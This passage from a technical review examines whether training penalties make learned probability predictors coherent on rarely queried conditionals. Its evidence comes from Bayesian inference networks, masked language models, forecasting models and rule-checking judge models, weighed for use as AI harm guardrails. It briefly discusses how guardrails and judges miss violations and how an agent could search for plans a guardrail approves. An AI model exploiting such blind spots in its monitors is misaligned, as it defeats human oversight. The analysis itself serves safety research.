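Their simplest model has ten unknown numbers, each with a standard normal prior, and one noisy measurement of each. The network learned from 1,024 simulated examples, and the penalty acted on 32 more datasets with measurements centered at 3. Only about two in a million simulated datasets lie as far from zero as one with all ten measurements at 3, so the simulations almost certainly included none. The tests used measurements centered at whole numbers from 0 to 11. The chance of simulating a dataset as far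 from zero as one with all ten measurements at 11 is about 10⁻¹²³.

Without the penalty, the network's posterior had almost no spread once the measurements reached 2. The exact posterior has a variance of 0.5 everywhere, so the network was extremely overconfident on the datasets it had least training for. With the penalty, its posteriors were nearly exact even far beyond 3. Four unlabeled datasets were enough for a clear gain. With 100 unknown numbers instead of ten, the penalty still helped considerably, but the posteriors were no longer close to exact.

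This extrapolates well past both the simulations and the penalized data, but the task is well suited to extrapolation because the exact posterior mean is always half the measurement. A network that has learned this rule around 3 only has to continue a straight line. The tests also moved away from the center only in the same direction as the penalized data, so a network could pass all of them and still fail at −3.

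A second model describes how a nerve cell's voltage changes over time, with seven parameters and 200 voltage readings per dataset. Mishra and colleagues applied the penalty to datasets whose parameters had twice the spread of those in the simulations, then tested on datasets whose parameters were shifted by two standard deviations. The penalty reduced the prediction error for almost all of the 1,000 test datasets. However, the datasets used for the penalty covered the test region.

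### Countries left out of the penalty

Tests on real data better show what happens with a dataset that the penalty was not applied to. Mishra and colleagues modeled yearly changes in air travel from 15 European countries to the United States. They trained on 1,024 simulations and applied the penalty to real data from 4, 8 or all 15 countries, then tested on all 15. The reference answers came from Stan, a program that runs the slow method.

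The table gives the average Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability must move, on average, to turn the network's posterior into the reference. The last column is an estimate calculated from these averages, assuming that posteriors for the eight penalized countries were as accurate as posteriors are when all 15 countries are penalized.

| Parameter | No penalty | 4 countries | 8 countries | All 15 | Implied for the 7 left out |
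|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.086 | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.006 | 0.068 |
| Effect of the previous change | 0.161 | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.009 | 0.105 |
| Effect of household debt | 0.154 | 0.112 | 0.068 | 0.014 | 0.130 |
| Effect of GDP per person | 0.119 | 0.102 | 0.064 | 0.013 | 0.122 |
| Noise (logarithm) | 0.304 | 0.282 | 0.170 | 0.011 | 0.352 |

Penalizing every country reduced the errors by a factor of 9 to 28. Penalizing only eight also improved the average errors, but most of that improvement may come from those eight. For two of the five parameters, the implied error in the other seven is no smaller than the average error without any penalty. This calculation is rough, because the seven may have been harder than average to begin with and the eight may have been less accurate than assumed.

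In *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*, Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2025) estimated marginal likelihoods for the same air travel data, country by country. The estimates for countries outside the penalty were better than they would have been without it, but not as good as those for the countries inside. The same happened with data from 17 people who had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were words. When the penalty covered only ten of them, the errors for the other seven were slightly larger.

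In both experiments the prior and the likelihood are known exactly, so any error in a posterior breaks the identity for that dataset and is a failure of coherence. The left-out countries and people therefore amount to conditional queries that the penalty never sampled. The penalty still reduced contradictions on these queries, but by less than on the sampled ones.

In artificial data, the benefit also shrank as datasets got further from those used for the penalty. Kucharský and colleagues applied the penalty to datasets centered at 5 and got almost perfect marginal likelihoods there, but a small error remained at 8. In a harder task, they compared two models of data with a shift between two groups and applied the penalty at a shift of 3. The penalty still helped at a shift of 6, but a clear bias remained.

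All of these penalties acted on at least some unusual data. A designer who can't anticipate the unusual queries could penalize only ordinary ones. One comparison by Mishra and colleagues resembles that situation. They trained networks on 40,960 simulations of the air travel model and applied the penalty to 32 simulated datasets, as Schmitt and colleagues had done, instead of to real ones. On the real countries, the error for the noise parameter was 0.459 with this penalty, 0.227 with no penalty, and 0.016 with a penalty on the real data. Penalizing simulated data gave a larger error than no penalty for four of the five parameters. In the model with ten measurements, the large gains also appeared only when the penalized data were centered at 1 or more, and not when they were centered at 0 like the simulations.

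### What the known likelihood contributes

These are the best positive results for trained coherence because they include independent reference answers and some queries that the penalty never sampled. But they rely on help that a general conditional predictor would not have.

With a known prior and likelihood, a network that is coherent on a dataset x is also accurate on it. If every θ gives the same estimate of p(x), the network's posterior must equal the prior times the likelihood, divided by a constant. Because a posterior must add up to 1, only one constant is possible, so the network's posterior is correct. Mishra and colleagues prove this and conclude that the penalty never conflicts with the data-fitting loss, because both have the same minimum.

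The proof fails if a second network has to learn the likelihood. For example, if one network always returns the prior as its posterior and the other gives the data the same likelihood under every θ, all the estimates of p(x) agree and the penalty is zero, even though both networks ignore the data. The coin-toss predictor described earlier has the same weakness, and the data-fitting loss that would rule out this failure has little effect where data are scarce.

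The experiments with learned likelihoods gave mixed results. Schmitt and colleagues used one in the two-crescent test, where the penalty helped greatly. With a deliberately inadequate likelihood network on a model of gene activity, they found no substantial loss of accuracy in the posterior. Mishra and colleagues still saw gains in the ten-measurement model, but with larger errors, especially in the spread of the posterior. They also used two learned networks to sharpen blurred images of handwritten zeros, and the penalty made the results visibly smoother and closer to the originals. In the word-recognition experiment, however, the penalty had no apparent benefit with a learned likelihood, even when it covered all 17 people, although the same coverage had given essentially correct results with the exact likelihood.

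Kucharský and colleagues suspect that the likelihood network has to be accurate near the true posterior, which nobody knows in advance. Training it on a wider range of simulations sometimes made the penalty more useful. They also let the penalty change only the posterior network, so that training could not remove a contradiction by making the likelihood network less accurate. This addresses the danger described earlier, that a penalty may lower a correct estimate of harm instead of raising the faulty conditional. It works because the designer has decided which of the two networks to trust.

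Bengio and colleagues' predictor would compute both sides of the product rule with one set of weights. A designer could keep the penalty from acting through one of the answers, but that answer would still change when the shared weights changed. The mixed results with learned likelihoods are therefore a better guide to such a predictor than the almost perfect results are.

### When training moves on

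The sampling distribution π can also change during training, so checks that were once common become rare. Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner (2026), in *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, studied an extreme case. They trained a network on simulations of a regression model, then applied the penalty to ten datasets in turn, nine of them real, without returning to earlier ones. Afterwards, the network did worse across the datasets than one trained without the penalty.

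When queries share weights, a correction on one can therefore improve others, as the defenders of trained coherence expect, but it can also damage them. The damage depended on how different the datasets were. In a third experiment, whose datasets came from similar studies of attention with average accuracies of 90% to 95%, the network showed no pronounced forgetting.

Each of the ten datasets consisted of ten subsets, and keeping one subset from every earlier dataset in the penalty prevented most of the forgetting. A small amount of continued sampling can thus protect a region, provided the designer knows that the region exists. The researchers also stopped using the simulation loss after the first stage, so a developer who kept the data-fitting loss running would probably see less forgetting than they did.

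### Neural processes

Conditional neural processes, the earlier example of a model that satisfies one law of probability and violates another, allow a more exact calculation. The network turns each observed point into a list of numbers, averages the lists, and uses the average to predict the value at any new location.

A conditional neural process averages its encodings of the observed points and uses that average to predict each new value separately. Multiplying these predictions keeps the marginal probabilities consistent but treats the new values as independent, so observing one should not change the prediction for another. It does, because the added observation changes the average. *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes* defines the gap as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions after and before the observation is added.

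With n points already observed, one more moves the average by 1/(n + 1) of the difference between the new point's list and the old average. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the movement, so the gap falls roughly as 1/n². If the network's predictions have a fixed spread and depend linearly on the average, the largest possible gap is

2B²H² / (σ²(n + 1)²)

B limits how strongly the prediction responds to the average, H limits the size of each point's list, and σ is the standard deviation of the prediction. If all three are 1, the gap can reach 0.5 nats with one observed point, 0.056 with five, and 0.0002 with 100. The worst case occurs when all the earlier observations agree and the new one is as different from them as possible. Gaps are therefore largest for a surprising condition with little other evidence, and many questions about unusual actions roughly fit this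 description.

The rate follows from a theorem about the architecture and involves no consistency penalty. The numerical checks used decoders that the researcher constructed instead of trained networks. The number of observations in a query, n, is also unrelated to how often training sampled that query. For example, a predictor could receive a detailed description of an accident without having been trained on accidents.

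The gap's definition is also a problem because, as the paper notes, a network with a gap of zero would ignore new evidence. A Bayesian estimating an average from n measurements adjusts the estimate by an amount proportional to 1/n after each new measurement, so by the same formula even a perfectly coherent Bayesian would have a gap, which falls as 1/n². The gap measures the error from treating new points as independent. If the network instead predicted them one at a time, updating after each, that error would disappear, but the joint probability might depend on which point came first, a kind of contradiction the gap does not measure.

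### Masked language models without a penalty

Masked language models are usually trained without a penalty for contradictions. They therefore show how much incoherence remains when a network fits its data well without being trained to be coherent.

Young and colleagues' count of degrees of freedom, mentioned earlier, shows how much freedom a model's predictions have to conflict with each other. For a text of L words from a vocabulary of V, a joint distribution has V^L − 1 adjustable numbers. Predicting each word from all the others takes L · (V^L − V^(L−1)) adjustable numbers, or almost L times as many when the vocabulary is large. For a text of 100 words, that is nearly 100 times as many as in the joint distribution, even when only one word is hidden at a time.

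Young and colleagues measured the resulting contradictions in RoBERTa, a masked model from 2019, using groups of four phrases such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs", each placed in the same sentence. The ratio of the probabilities of "cats" and "dogs" after "brown" is how many times more likely "brown cats" is than "brown dogs". Three more ratios compare "brown dogs" with "white dogs", "white dogs" with "white cats", and "white cats" with "brown cats". If the model is coherent, the four ratios multiply to 1, so any seven of the eight probabilities involved determine the eighth.

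Over 7,431 such groups, the probability the model assigned differed from the one implied by the other seven by an average of 0.84 in natural logarithms for the smaller version of RoBERTa and 0.79 for the larger, which is a factor of more than two in both cases. Some implied probabilities were above 1. The contradictions were only slightly smaller in the larger model, and two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

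The contradictions also affected answers. Young and colleagues gave UL2, a model with 20 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions from a broad knowledge test and varied which words they hid. Two ways of hiding words led to different choices on 14% of questions on average. Taking the most confident of several answers often improved accuracy, so the conflicting predictions contained different useful information and were not just noisy versions of the correct answer.

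These models are old and far weaker than current ones, but *DUEL* (2026) confirms that a masked diffusion network still produces a different distribution for each rule about which words to reveal first. *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that generating one word at a time gives the same distribution in every order if the network's conditionals are exact, but errors in the conditionals can make the distributions differ. Better training should therefore reduce these differences, but neither result shows how quickly they shrink for word patterns that training seldom hides.

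### Incoherence and sampling frequency

No published study appears to plot incoherence against how often training sampled a query. The experiments on air travel and word recognition compare datasets the penalty covered with datasets it didn't, which gives two points on such a curve. They don't compare a check that training draws once in a thousand steps with one it draws once in a million. They also don't include a case where the correct answer to an unsampled query differs sharply from the pattern in the sampled ones, as it might if two familiar chemicals reacted in an unfamiliar way.

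*Don't Cut Corners* (2026) comes closest to such a plot. It compares five ways of choosing the parameters for simulations and maps the accuracy of the resulting networks over a grid of 100 points. Networks trained with some simulations from outside the original range were more accurate near its edge. The map shows how accuracy depends on where training samples fall, but it measures only distance from the reference posterior, not whether separately learned answers are consistent with each other.

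Masked models would be convenient for measuring how coherence varies with training frequency, because their designers choose how often each pattern of hidden words appears in training. Young and colleagues report how disagreement grows as the number of patterns compared rises from two to ten, but not how it varies with the frequency of each pattern.

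## Evidence from language models that forecast and judge

Language models that make forecasts are the closest existing systems to the predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose. They accept questions in ordinary language, including conditional ones, and can give one probability per call. Several groups have measured how coherent these probabilities are, and a few have trained models to make them more coherent.

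Training that makes a model more coherent on some checks could also improve its coherence in three other cases. The first is new questions under the same probability law. For example, a model trained on negation with questions about football matches might also handle negation with questions about elections. The second is other laws, so that a model trained on negation also follows the product rule more closely. The third is rare conditions, such as the probability of harm after an action that almost nobody takes. A safety argument depends on improvement under rare conditions, but the training experiments mostly test new questions under the same law.

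### A penalty for every law at once

Most consistency losses test one law of probability at a time. *Revealed Rationality*, a 2026 note by the economist Isaiah Andrews, proposes a penalty that tests all of them together on any set of events a designer chooses. A bettor may buy or sell a bet on each event at the model's own prices, with stakes whose sizes add up to at most 1. The penalty is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee:

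L(p) = max over stakes b of [ min over outcomes of Σ bᵢ · (1ᵢ − pᵢ) ]

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for event i, bᵢ is the stake on it (negative for a sale), and 1ᵢ equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The outcomes are the logically possible combinations of events. By de Finetti's theorem, L(p) is zero exactly when the answers are coherent. Finding the best stakes is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently.

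*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) shows that the penalty, L(p), is also the smallest number d such that moving every answer by at most d would make the whole set coherent. In one of the paper's examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a stock return in one range, 0.3833 to a return in the next range, and 0.8167 to a return in either. The first two answers add up to only 0.7833, so a bettor who buys a third of a unit of each narrow bet and sells a third of a unit of the wide one makes about 0.011 whatever happens. Raising the first two answers by about 0.011 each and lowering the third by the same amount would remove the contradiction.

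The linear program tests all the answers together, so it detects contradictions that smaller checks miss. In the earlier example of three statements that supposedly always differ from one another, every check on a pair passed. If the program includes, for each pair, the event that the two statements differ, L is one third, because the three probabilities can add up to at most 2 and the model's answers add up to 3.

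The test is complete only for the answers the designer has collected, so a model that passes could still contradict itself on the next question. The number of outcomes can double with each added event, so batches of unrelated events have to stay small. When a batch contains two unrelated contradictions, the bettor does best by putting the whole stake on the larger one. The smaller one then adds nothing to the penalty, and training provides no signal to correct it.

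This is a serious weakness for rare conditions. The published program covers only unconditional events, but a designer could add conditional probabilities by allowing bets that are void if the condition fails. In the earlier example of an unusual action, the predictor answers 0.01 for the probability of harm given the action, while its other answers imply 0.5. With a conditional bet included, the penalty L is about 0.000024. Rounding ordinary answers to four decimal places can produce a penalty twice as large. On the log-odds scale, the penalty also pushes the joint estimate of action and harm down about forty times harder than it pushes the faulty conditional up, so it has much the same bias as the plain squared residual.

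*Revealed Rationality* is a conceptual note and reports no training run, so whether this penalty works in practice is an open question, but it does describe related training results. Betz and Richardson found in 2023 that self-training made language models trained on synthetic data more coherent. In 2026, Kim and others fine-tuned language models with a self-consistency loss based on the law that a probability should not, on average, change when new evidence arrives, and violations of that law fell. Qiu and others trained models in 2026 to imitate the predictions of a Bayesian model, and the gains in performance carried over to new tasks. This last result is encouraging for trained coherence, but the models learned from correct answers, which nobody can supply for the harm queries a guardrail would face.

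### New questions under the same rule

*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed figures on transfer to new questions. Judge models were given a conversation and 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published guidelines for its models. The judge decides whether the AI's reply breaks the rules, answering yes, no or unsure. A reply that breaks one rule breaks the set, so the judge's verdict on the whole set should match the strictest verdict it gives when it sees each rule alone.

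Coherence trained by a penalty often doesn't extend to rarely queried conditional probabilities. In one conversation, a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and the AI gives typical doses and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it judged only the rule against regulated advice, but found none when it was given all 57 rules. Across six judge models, the single-rule and 57-rule verdicts disagreed on roughly 40% to 80% of 500 conversations. With only two rules, the disagreement rate was about 10% to 30%.

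Liao and colleagues then trained Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, on about 4,100 other conversations. For each one, the model produced eight verdicts on the whole set of rules, and reinforcement learning rewarded those that matched the untrained model's rule-by-rule verdicts. On the 500 test conversations, the disagreement rate fell from 70.9% to 37.5%.

Training could also have removed the disagreement by making the model more lenient about each rule. To prevent this, an additional penalty kept its rule-by-rule verdicts close to the original ones. Training changed only 3.7% of those verdicts, compared with 36.4% of the verdicts on the whole set. Kucharský and colleagues protected their likelihood network in a similar way.

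So coherence can extend to unseen questions, though more than a third of the verdicts still disagreed after training. The training method may also matter. In preliminary experiments, Liao and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train models to imitate examples of consistent reasoning. They report that these models tended to generalize poorly to new conversations, but give no figures.

The lower disagreement rate also needs some caution. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, became much more consistent after the same training, but it answered yes to almost every question about the whole set of rules. With 57 rules, including vague ones such as being warm and being concise, a judge will find some violation in most replies, so a constant yes is usually consistent. A constant yes might even produce fewer disagreements than the trained Gemma model. If nearly all of the original disagreements were cases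 where the judge answered yes for a single rule but not for the whole set, a constant yes would disagree at most about 30% of the time. The trained Gemma model did use all three verdicts, so it had learned something more useful than this shortcut.

The test conversations came from the same three collections as the training conversations, and the rules were the same, so the experiment measures transfer to new questions under one consistency requirement. That requirement is also looser than a law of probability, because a judge model could have good reason to interpret a rule in light of the rules around it, as lawyers do with legal provisions.

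### Other laws of probability

Training for accuracy could also make a model more coherent, because the correct probabilities are coherent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) provides a test. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions from news articles, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date, and on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and well-judged confidence. No reward depended on whether the answers to different questions were consistent with each other.

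The researchers compared the trained model, OpenForecaster, with the original on the ten checks that Paleka and colleagues designed. The arbitrage score is the guaranteed profit described earlier. The frequentist score measures how many standard deviations the model's answers lie from those of a hypothetical forecaster that simulates the world many times and counts how often each event happens. Lower is better for both scores.

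| Check | Arbitrage score before | Arbitrage score after | Change in arbitrage score | Change in frequentist score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% | +37% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% | −17% |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% | −39% |
| And-or | 0.033 | 0.025 | −25% | −9% |
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% | −42% |
| Or | 0.022 | 0.019 | −12% | +28% |
| But | 0.040 | 0.027 | −31% | −14% |
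| Product rule | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% | −2% |
| Chained product rule | 0.036 | 0.035 | −3% | +1% |
| Total probability | 0.041 | 0.034 | −18% | −19% |
| Average | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% | −4% |

(The main text of the paper gives improvements of 44% and 19%, but the scores for the individual checks support the smaller averages.)

Most checks improved without any consistency penalty. The largest percentage improvement was on conjunctions, where the score was already low, and negation worsened by more than conjunctions improved in absolute terms. Without negation, the averages would have fallen by 25% and 9%. Chandak and colleagues don't explain why negation worsened. A general shift toward lower probabilities could be the cause, since a statement and its negation would then both get too little probability, but the averages don't show whether this happened.

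The results for conditional probabilities are weaker. Consistency with the product rule improved by 15% on one score and 2% on the other, and consistency with the chained version hardly changed. The table has no error margins, so changes of a few percent may be noise. Still, a model can become clearly better at forecasting while its results on the checks most relevant to a guardrail barely change.

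In an older experiment, Paleka and colleagues tried to improve coherence directly, without training. They built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that runs on top of an existing model. When a user asks a question, the program generates a related one, such as its negation, and gets the model's answers to both. It then calculates a consistent pair of probabilities and returns the one for the original question.

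Even this procedure doesn't guarantee consistency on the law it uses. Suppose a model answers 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. For the original question, the procedure compares the first two answers and returns about 0.55. For the first paraphrase, it compares the second and third answers and returns about 0.65. The two repaired answers still disagree. Repeating the procedure on its own output helps, and the researchers went up to four levels deep with GPT-4o-mini.

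The repaired answers became more consistent under the laws that the program used, and a version that used both negation and paraphrase improved consistency under both laws. But Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement in accuracy or in consistency under other laws.

This result provides little evidence for or against consistency penalties, because ArbitrageForecaster repairs answers at query time and leaves the model's weights alone. The model therefore can't learn from one repair how to answer another question. A penalty changes weights that all the answers share. Paleka and colleagues suggest training a model on its repaired answers, which would test whether the gains spread to other questions, but they didn't try it.

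In the same study, forecasters that violated the product rule less also tended to make more accurate forecasts. The correlation between the arbitrage score and the forecasting error was 0.92 on questions from prediction markets and 0.71 on questions written from news articles. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. One likely reason they were lower is that the constant answer of 0.5, described earlier, passes the negation check but fails the product rule.

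These correlations compare different models, and a stronger model may be both more coherent and more accurate without either causing the other. ArbitrageForecaster raised coherence on some checks without reliably raising accuracy. A violation of the product rule is therefore a useful warning sign before the true answers are known, but a model trained directly on the rule might satisfy it without having become a better forecaster.

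### Contradictions in recent models

Andrews and Sarkar used the linear program to measure how incoherent recent models are. They showed each model 60 days of returns for a stock and divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges. They combined these ranges into 14 events, such as a return in the lowest range, or in either of the middle two. The model gave a probability for each event in a separate call. The main comparison covered 15 models and 100 combinations of stock and date.

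GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, was the most coherent, ahead of larger commercial models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Its average guaranteed profit was 0.0021, so moving its answers by about 0.2 percentage points would typically make them coherent. Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent, needed changes of about 20 percentage points. Accuracy varied much less than coherence, but the models ranked similarly on both (rank correlation 0.91).

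A developer who saw an average as low as GPT-OSS-120B's 0.0021 could not rule out a contradiction like the one about the unusual action, because that average is about 85 times the contradiction's penalty of 0.000024. An average that low is probably still reassuring for everyday forecasts.

Contradictions also grew when the questions had more logical connections. Adding questions about two stocks together raised GPT-OSS-120B's average incoherence by 0.0024. Part of such an increase is automatic, because adding events to a set can never lower the guaranteed profit. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of equal size. Each contained the probabilities of the four ranges for one stock and four joint probabilities involving a second stock. In the "linked" sets, the four joint probabilities had to sum to the probability of one of the ranges. In the "dispersed" sets, they belonged to different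 ranges, so they had no such total to match. Incoherence was higher in the linked sets by 0.001 for two stocks, and by 0.002 in a similar comparison for two days.

The linked sets impose one more equation, so a model has one more way to fail. In a real question about harm, such as one about an accident involving a chemical, a valve, an alarm and an operator, each new element also adds constraints that the answers must satisfy. Good results on short, separate questions will therefore tend to overstate a model's coherence on such cases.

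The researchers added a short, seemingly irrelevant note to each question, such as a remark that the user had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of these notes made the answers significantly less coherent. Incoherence rose most, by up to about a factor of ten, when the note said that the user felt optimistic or that their gut feeling was around 70%. The answers to the 14 questions should have been consistent with each other even if some notes carried a little information about the stock.

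This matters even for questions that training covers well. A designer might confirm that the predictor is coherent about mixing two cleaning products, and a user could then ask the same question but add a story about their morning. Nearly every query to a guardrail will include details that no check covered.

Random variation explains little of this incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, and averaging repeated answers brought only a modest improvement.

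The incoherence almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one call, and what remained was about as much as rounding would produce. Liao and colleagues found a similar pattern in judge models. When a judge had to list its verdict on every rule before judging the whole set, its final verdict nearly always matched the list but still often conflicted with the verdicts from separate calls. These models can apply the relevant laws when the questions appear together, but their answers are harder to keep consistent across separate calls, which is what an amortized predictor has to do with every query.

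An operator could take advantage of this by asking about a rare harm and several related events in one call. But when the judge models considered the rules together in a single call, their verdicts agreed partly because they no longer reported violations they had found when considering the rules separately. An operator who checked only for agreement within the call would have missed those violations.

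Andrews and Sarkar suggest training models with a reward that the linear program computes from the coherence of a whole group of answers. They didn't train any models in their study, so it doesn't show whether coherence learned on groups of questions would carry over to questions asked alone.

### Rare conditions

None of these experiments tests whether trained coherence reaches rare conditions. In most cases the design rules it out.

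To build conditional questions, Paleka and colleagues had a language model score 2,000 possible pairs of events by how relevant they were to each other, and kept the top 200 for each check. They did this to exclude questions such as whether SpaceX will reach a certain value given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. That makes sense for a forecasting benchmark, but training will also rarely sample questions that connect apparently unrelated events. OpenForecaster's test used the same researchers' questions about events up to 2028, so its results on the product rule also concern pairs of events that seem related.

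The stock market questions involve ordinary events. Even the least likely ones, such as two stocks both falling sharply on the same day, have probabilities of a few percent. The study of judge models could not properly test some of the gravest prohibitions because almost none of the 500 conversations broke them. Liao and colleagues think this is why those rules show no significant difference between the two kinds of verdict. The results therefore don't show that judges apply the gravest rules consistently.

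Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, measure how well a model's next-word probabilities satisfy logical rules about negation, mutual exclusion and consistency. They point out that a low next-word probability need not mean that a statement is improbable. A small model gave "airplane" a probability of only 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" because many other words would fit as well, even though the completed sentence is true. They therefore adjust each probability for the number of plausible alternatives.

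They also correct for rules that are easy to satisfy by chance. The rule "if a, then b" holds in three of the four combinations of true and false, so a model that satisfies it with probability 0.75 scores 0, and only a model that satisfies it perfectly scores 1. The correction doesn't solve the problem of rare conditions. If a has a probability of 0.0001, the rule can fail in only one case in 10,000, so the model scores above 0.999 whatever probability it gives b when a is true. A designer who tested the rule "if someone mixes these two cleaners, there will be toxic gas" would get a nearly perfect score even from a model that couldn't predict the gas.

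Richardson and colleagues found that larger models satisfied some rules less often than smaller ones, which suggests that developers can't rely on scale alone to remove contradictions on rarely asked questions. In the stock market results, by contrast, more accurate models were usually more coherent.

Andrews and Sarkar also asked about a stock's return on a single day two, five or ten years later, on the condition that the stock still existed. This is the closest these studies come to an unfamiliar question. Average incoherence was between 0.007 and 0.008, compared with 0.0021 for the next day. However, the condition is fairly common, and every question in a set shared it, so the test didn't compare conditional answers with unconditional ones. Incoherence could have increased because such questions are rare in the training data, because the instructions were longer, or both. To separate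 these explanations, researchers would have to know how often each kind of question appeared in the training data.

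## Whether training can be aimed at the conditionals that matter for harm

None of the training experiments on language models included questions about rare harms. If such questions are too rare for training to reach by chance, the designer can sample them on purpose, as Bengio and colleagues do in their design. Their Requirement 5.17 reserves at least a designer-chosen share τ of the sampling distribution π for the guardrail's harm queries, including every query whose released answer could change the probability of the harmful event.

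### What a reserved share guarantees

Suppose a designer reserves the same share for consistency checks on harm. Let L be the consistency loss and M the mean squared residual over the harm checks alone. These checks contribute at least τ · M to L, so

M ≤ L / τ

If L is one in a million and τ is 0.01, meaning 1% of the training is reserved for harm checks, then M is at most 0.0001 and the typical residual on a harm check is at most 0.01. Without a reserved share, the harm checks might have a combined weight of one in a million, and every one of them could have a residual of 1 at the same loss.

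Increasing the share of training spent on harm checks, τ, lowers the limit on the typical residual only in proportion to 1/√τ. Spending half of all training on harm checks would lower that limit from 0.01 to 0.0014.

M is again an average over a very large class of questions. For example, there are a trillion questions that combine one of 1,000 actions, one of 1,000 tools or substances, one of 1,000 settings and one of 1,000 outcomes. A run that draws a billion checks and uses 1% of them on harm covers at most ten million of these questions, or one in 100,000. By Markov's inequality, up to 1% of the class could have residuals above 0.1, which is ten billion questions if π weights them equally.

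Contradictions about rare conditions barely increase plain squared residuals. For an action with a probability of 0.0001, a limit of 0.01 would therefore allow any estimate of harm. The reserved share is useful for these queries only if the residuals are logarithmic, so that a residual of 0.01 means a disagreement of about 1%.

Requirement 5.17 also restricts how a designer may choose the harm queries. π must give equal weight to queries that differ only by a relabeling of future events that leaves the prior unchanged, so that training doesn't favor one future over another. In the earlier example of a number that moves left or right, a designer who includes queries about reaching +5 must include queries about reaching −5 equally often. Exact mirror images of real accidents are hard to identify, so it is unclear how much this would constrain designers in practice.

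### Reweighting rare cases

Within the reserved share, a designer still has to decide which harm checks to draw. Importance sampling draws rare cases more often than π would and scales down their contribution in proportion. Suppose a check has a weight of one in a billion. A program could draw it once in a thousand steps and multiply its squared residual by one in a million. The expected loss stays the same, but the check is drawn about ten times in 10,000 steps, whereas sampling from π would take ten billion steps to draw it that often.

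With the correction, importance sampling is a good way to measure rare failures. In training, it reduces the noise in the penalty but does not change the penalty's expected size. The check still has a weight of one in a billion, so a low loss permits the same large residual. To give the check more weight, the designer has to leave out the correction, which amounts to choosing a new π.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, sample answers from that version, and reweight them by how likely the original model was to produce them. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method can estimate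 a probability of about 0.0001 from 500 samples, although 500 answers from the original model would have only about a 5% chance of including a harmful one.

They also found that ordinary rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude. If harm estimates are similarly sensitive, checking the estimate for one wording provides little evidence about the estimate for another. Angell and colleagues could still predict average and worst-case harm on unseen requests by extrapolating from the extremes in a test set. But this assumes that new requests resemble the old ones, and an agent looking for a plan that the guardrail will approve has no reason to limit itself to similar requests.

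### Estimating how often a network fails

Importance sampling has to produce a rare case before it can reweight it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that producing such a case is at least as hard as finding an input that triggers the behavior in adversarial training. It suggests avoiding the search by fitting a distribution to the network's internal activations on ordinary inputs, then calculating how often activations from that distribution would lead to the rare output.

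*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares such methods on small transformers, for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling over inputs often found no trigger and returned an estimate of zero, which someone running a safety test could easily mistake for evidence that the model is safe.

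Their own method adapts multilevel splitting. The program starts with many samples and scores how close each one comes to the rare event. It discards the samples that score below a threshold, copies the rest, and changes the copies slightly while keeping them above the threshold. Then it raises the threshold and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions that survived each round. If half survive each round, 30 rounds reach a probability of about one in a billion, since 0.5³⁰ is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰.

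A designer could use the size of the logarithmic residual as the score and estimate how often harm checks fail badly. The estimate would be only as accurate as the fitted distribution, because the program moves through activations instead of questions. It may count activations that no question would produce, or miss some that real questions produce. The estimate also applies to only one distribution of queries, and it gives the frequency of failures across that distribution without showing that the check works on any particular query.

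The most accurate method in these tests depended on the cost of each kind of error. When underestimates and overestimates cost about the same, multilevel splitting was better in two of the three models and nearly tied in the other. When underestimates cost much more, an older method could win because it tended to overestimate. One loss of the second kind, for a true probability q and an estimate p, is

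ln(p/q) + q/p − 1

The loss is 6.7 when an estimate is ten times too low and 1.4 when it is ten times too high, but the loss is still smallest when the estimate is correct.

A designer could use the same formula to make a consistency penalty favor caution, by treating the implied conditional as q and the stated one as p, and letting training change only p. In the example of the unusual action, where the stated probability of harm is 0.01 and the implied one is 0.5, the penalty would be 45. If the stated probability were 0.5 and the implied one 0.01, it would be 2.9. Training would then push hardest where the direct answer understates a danger that the other answers imply. This would not help if the implied value is the wrong one.

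### Searching for checks that fail

A program can compute a residual without being given the right answer, so developers could reward a second language model for writing questions about harm that produce large residuals, then train the predictor on those questions. Wang and colleagues' method, described earlier, similarly searches for the largest residuals of a differential equation. Because the predictor uses the same weights for all its answers, each correction might also fix its answers to many similar questions that the second model never wrote.

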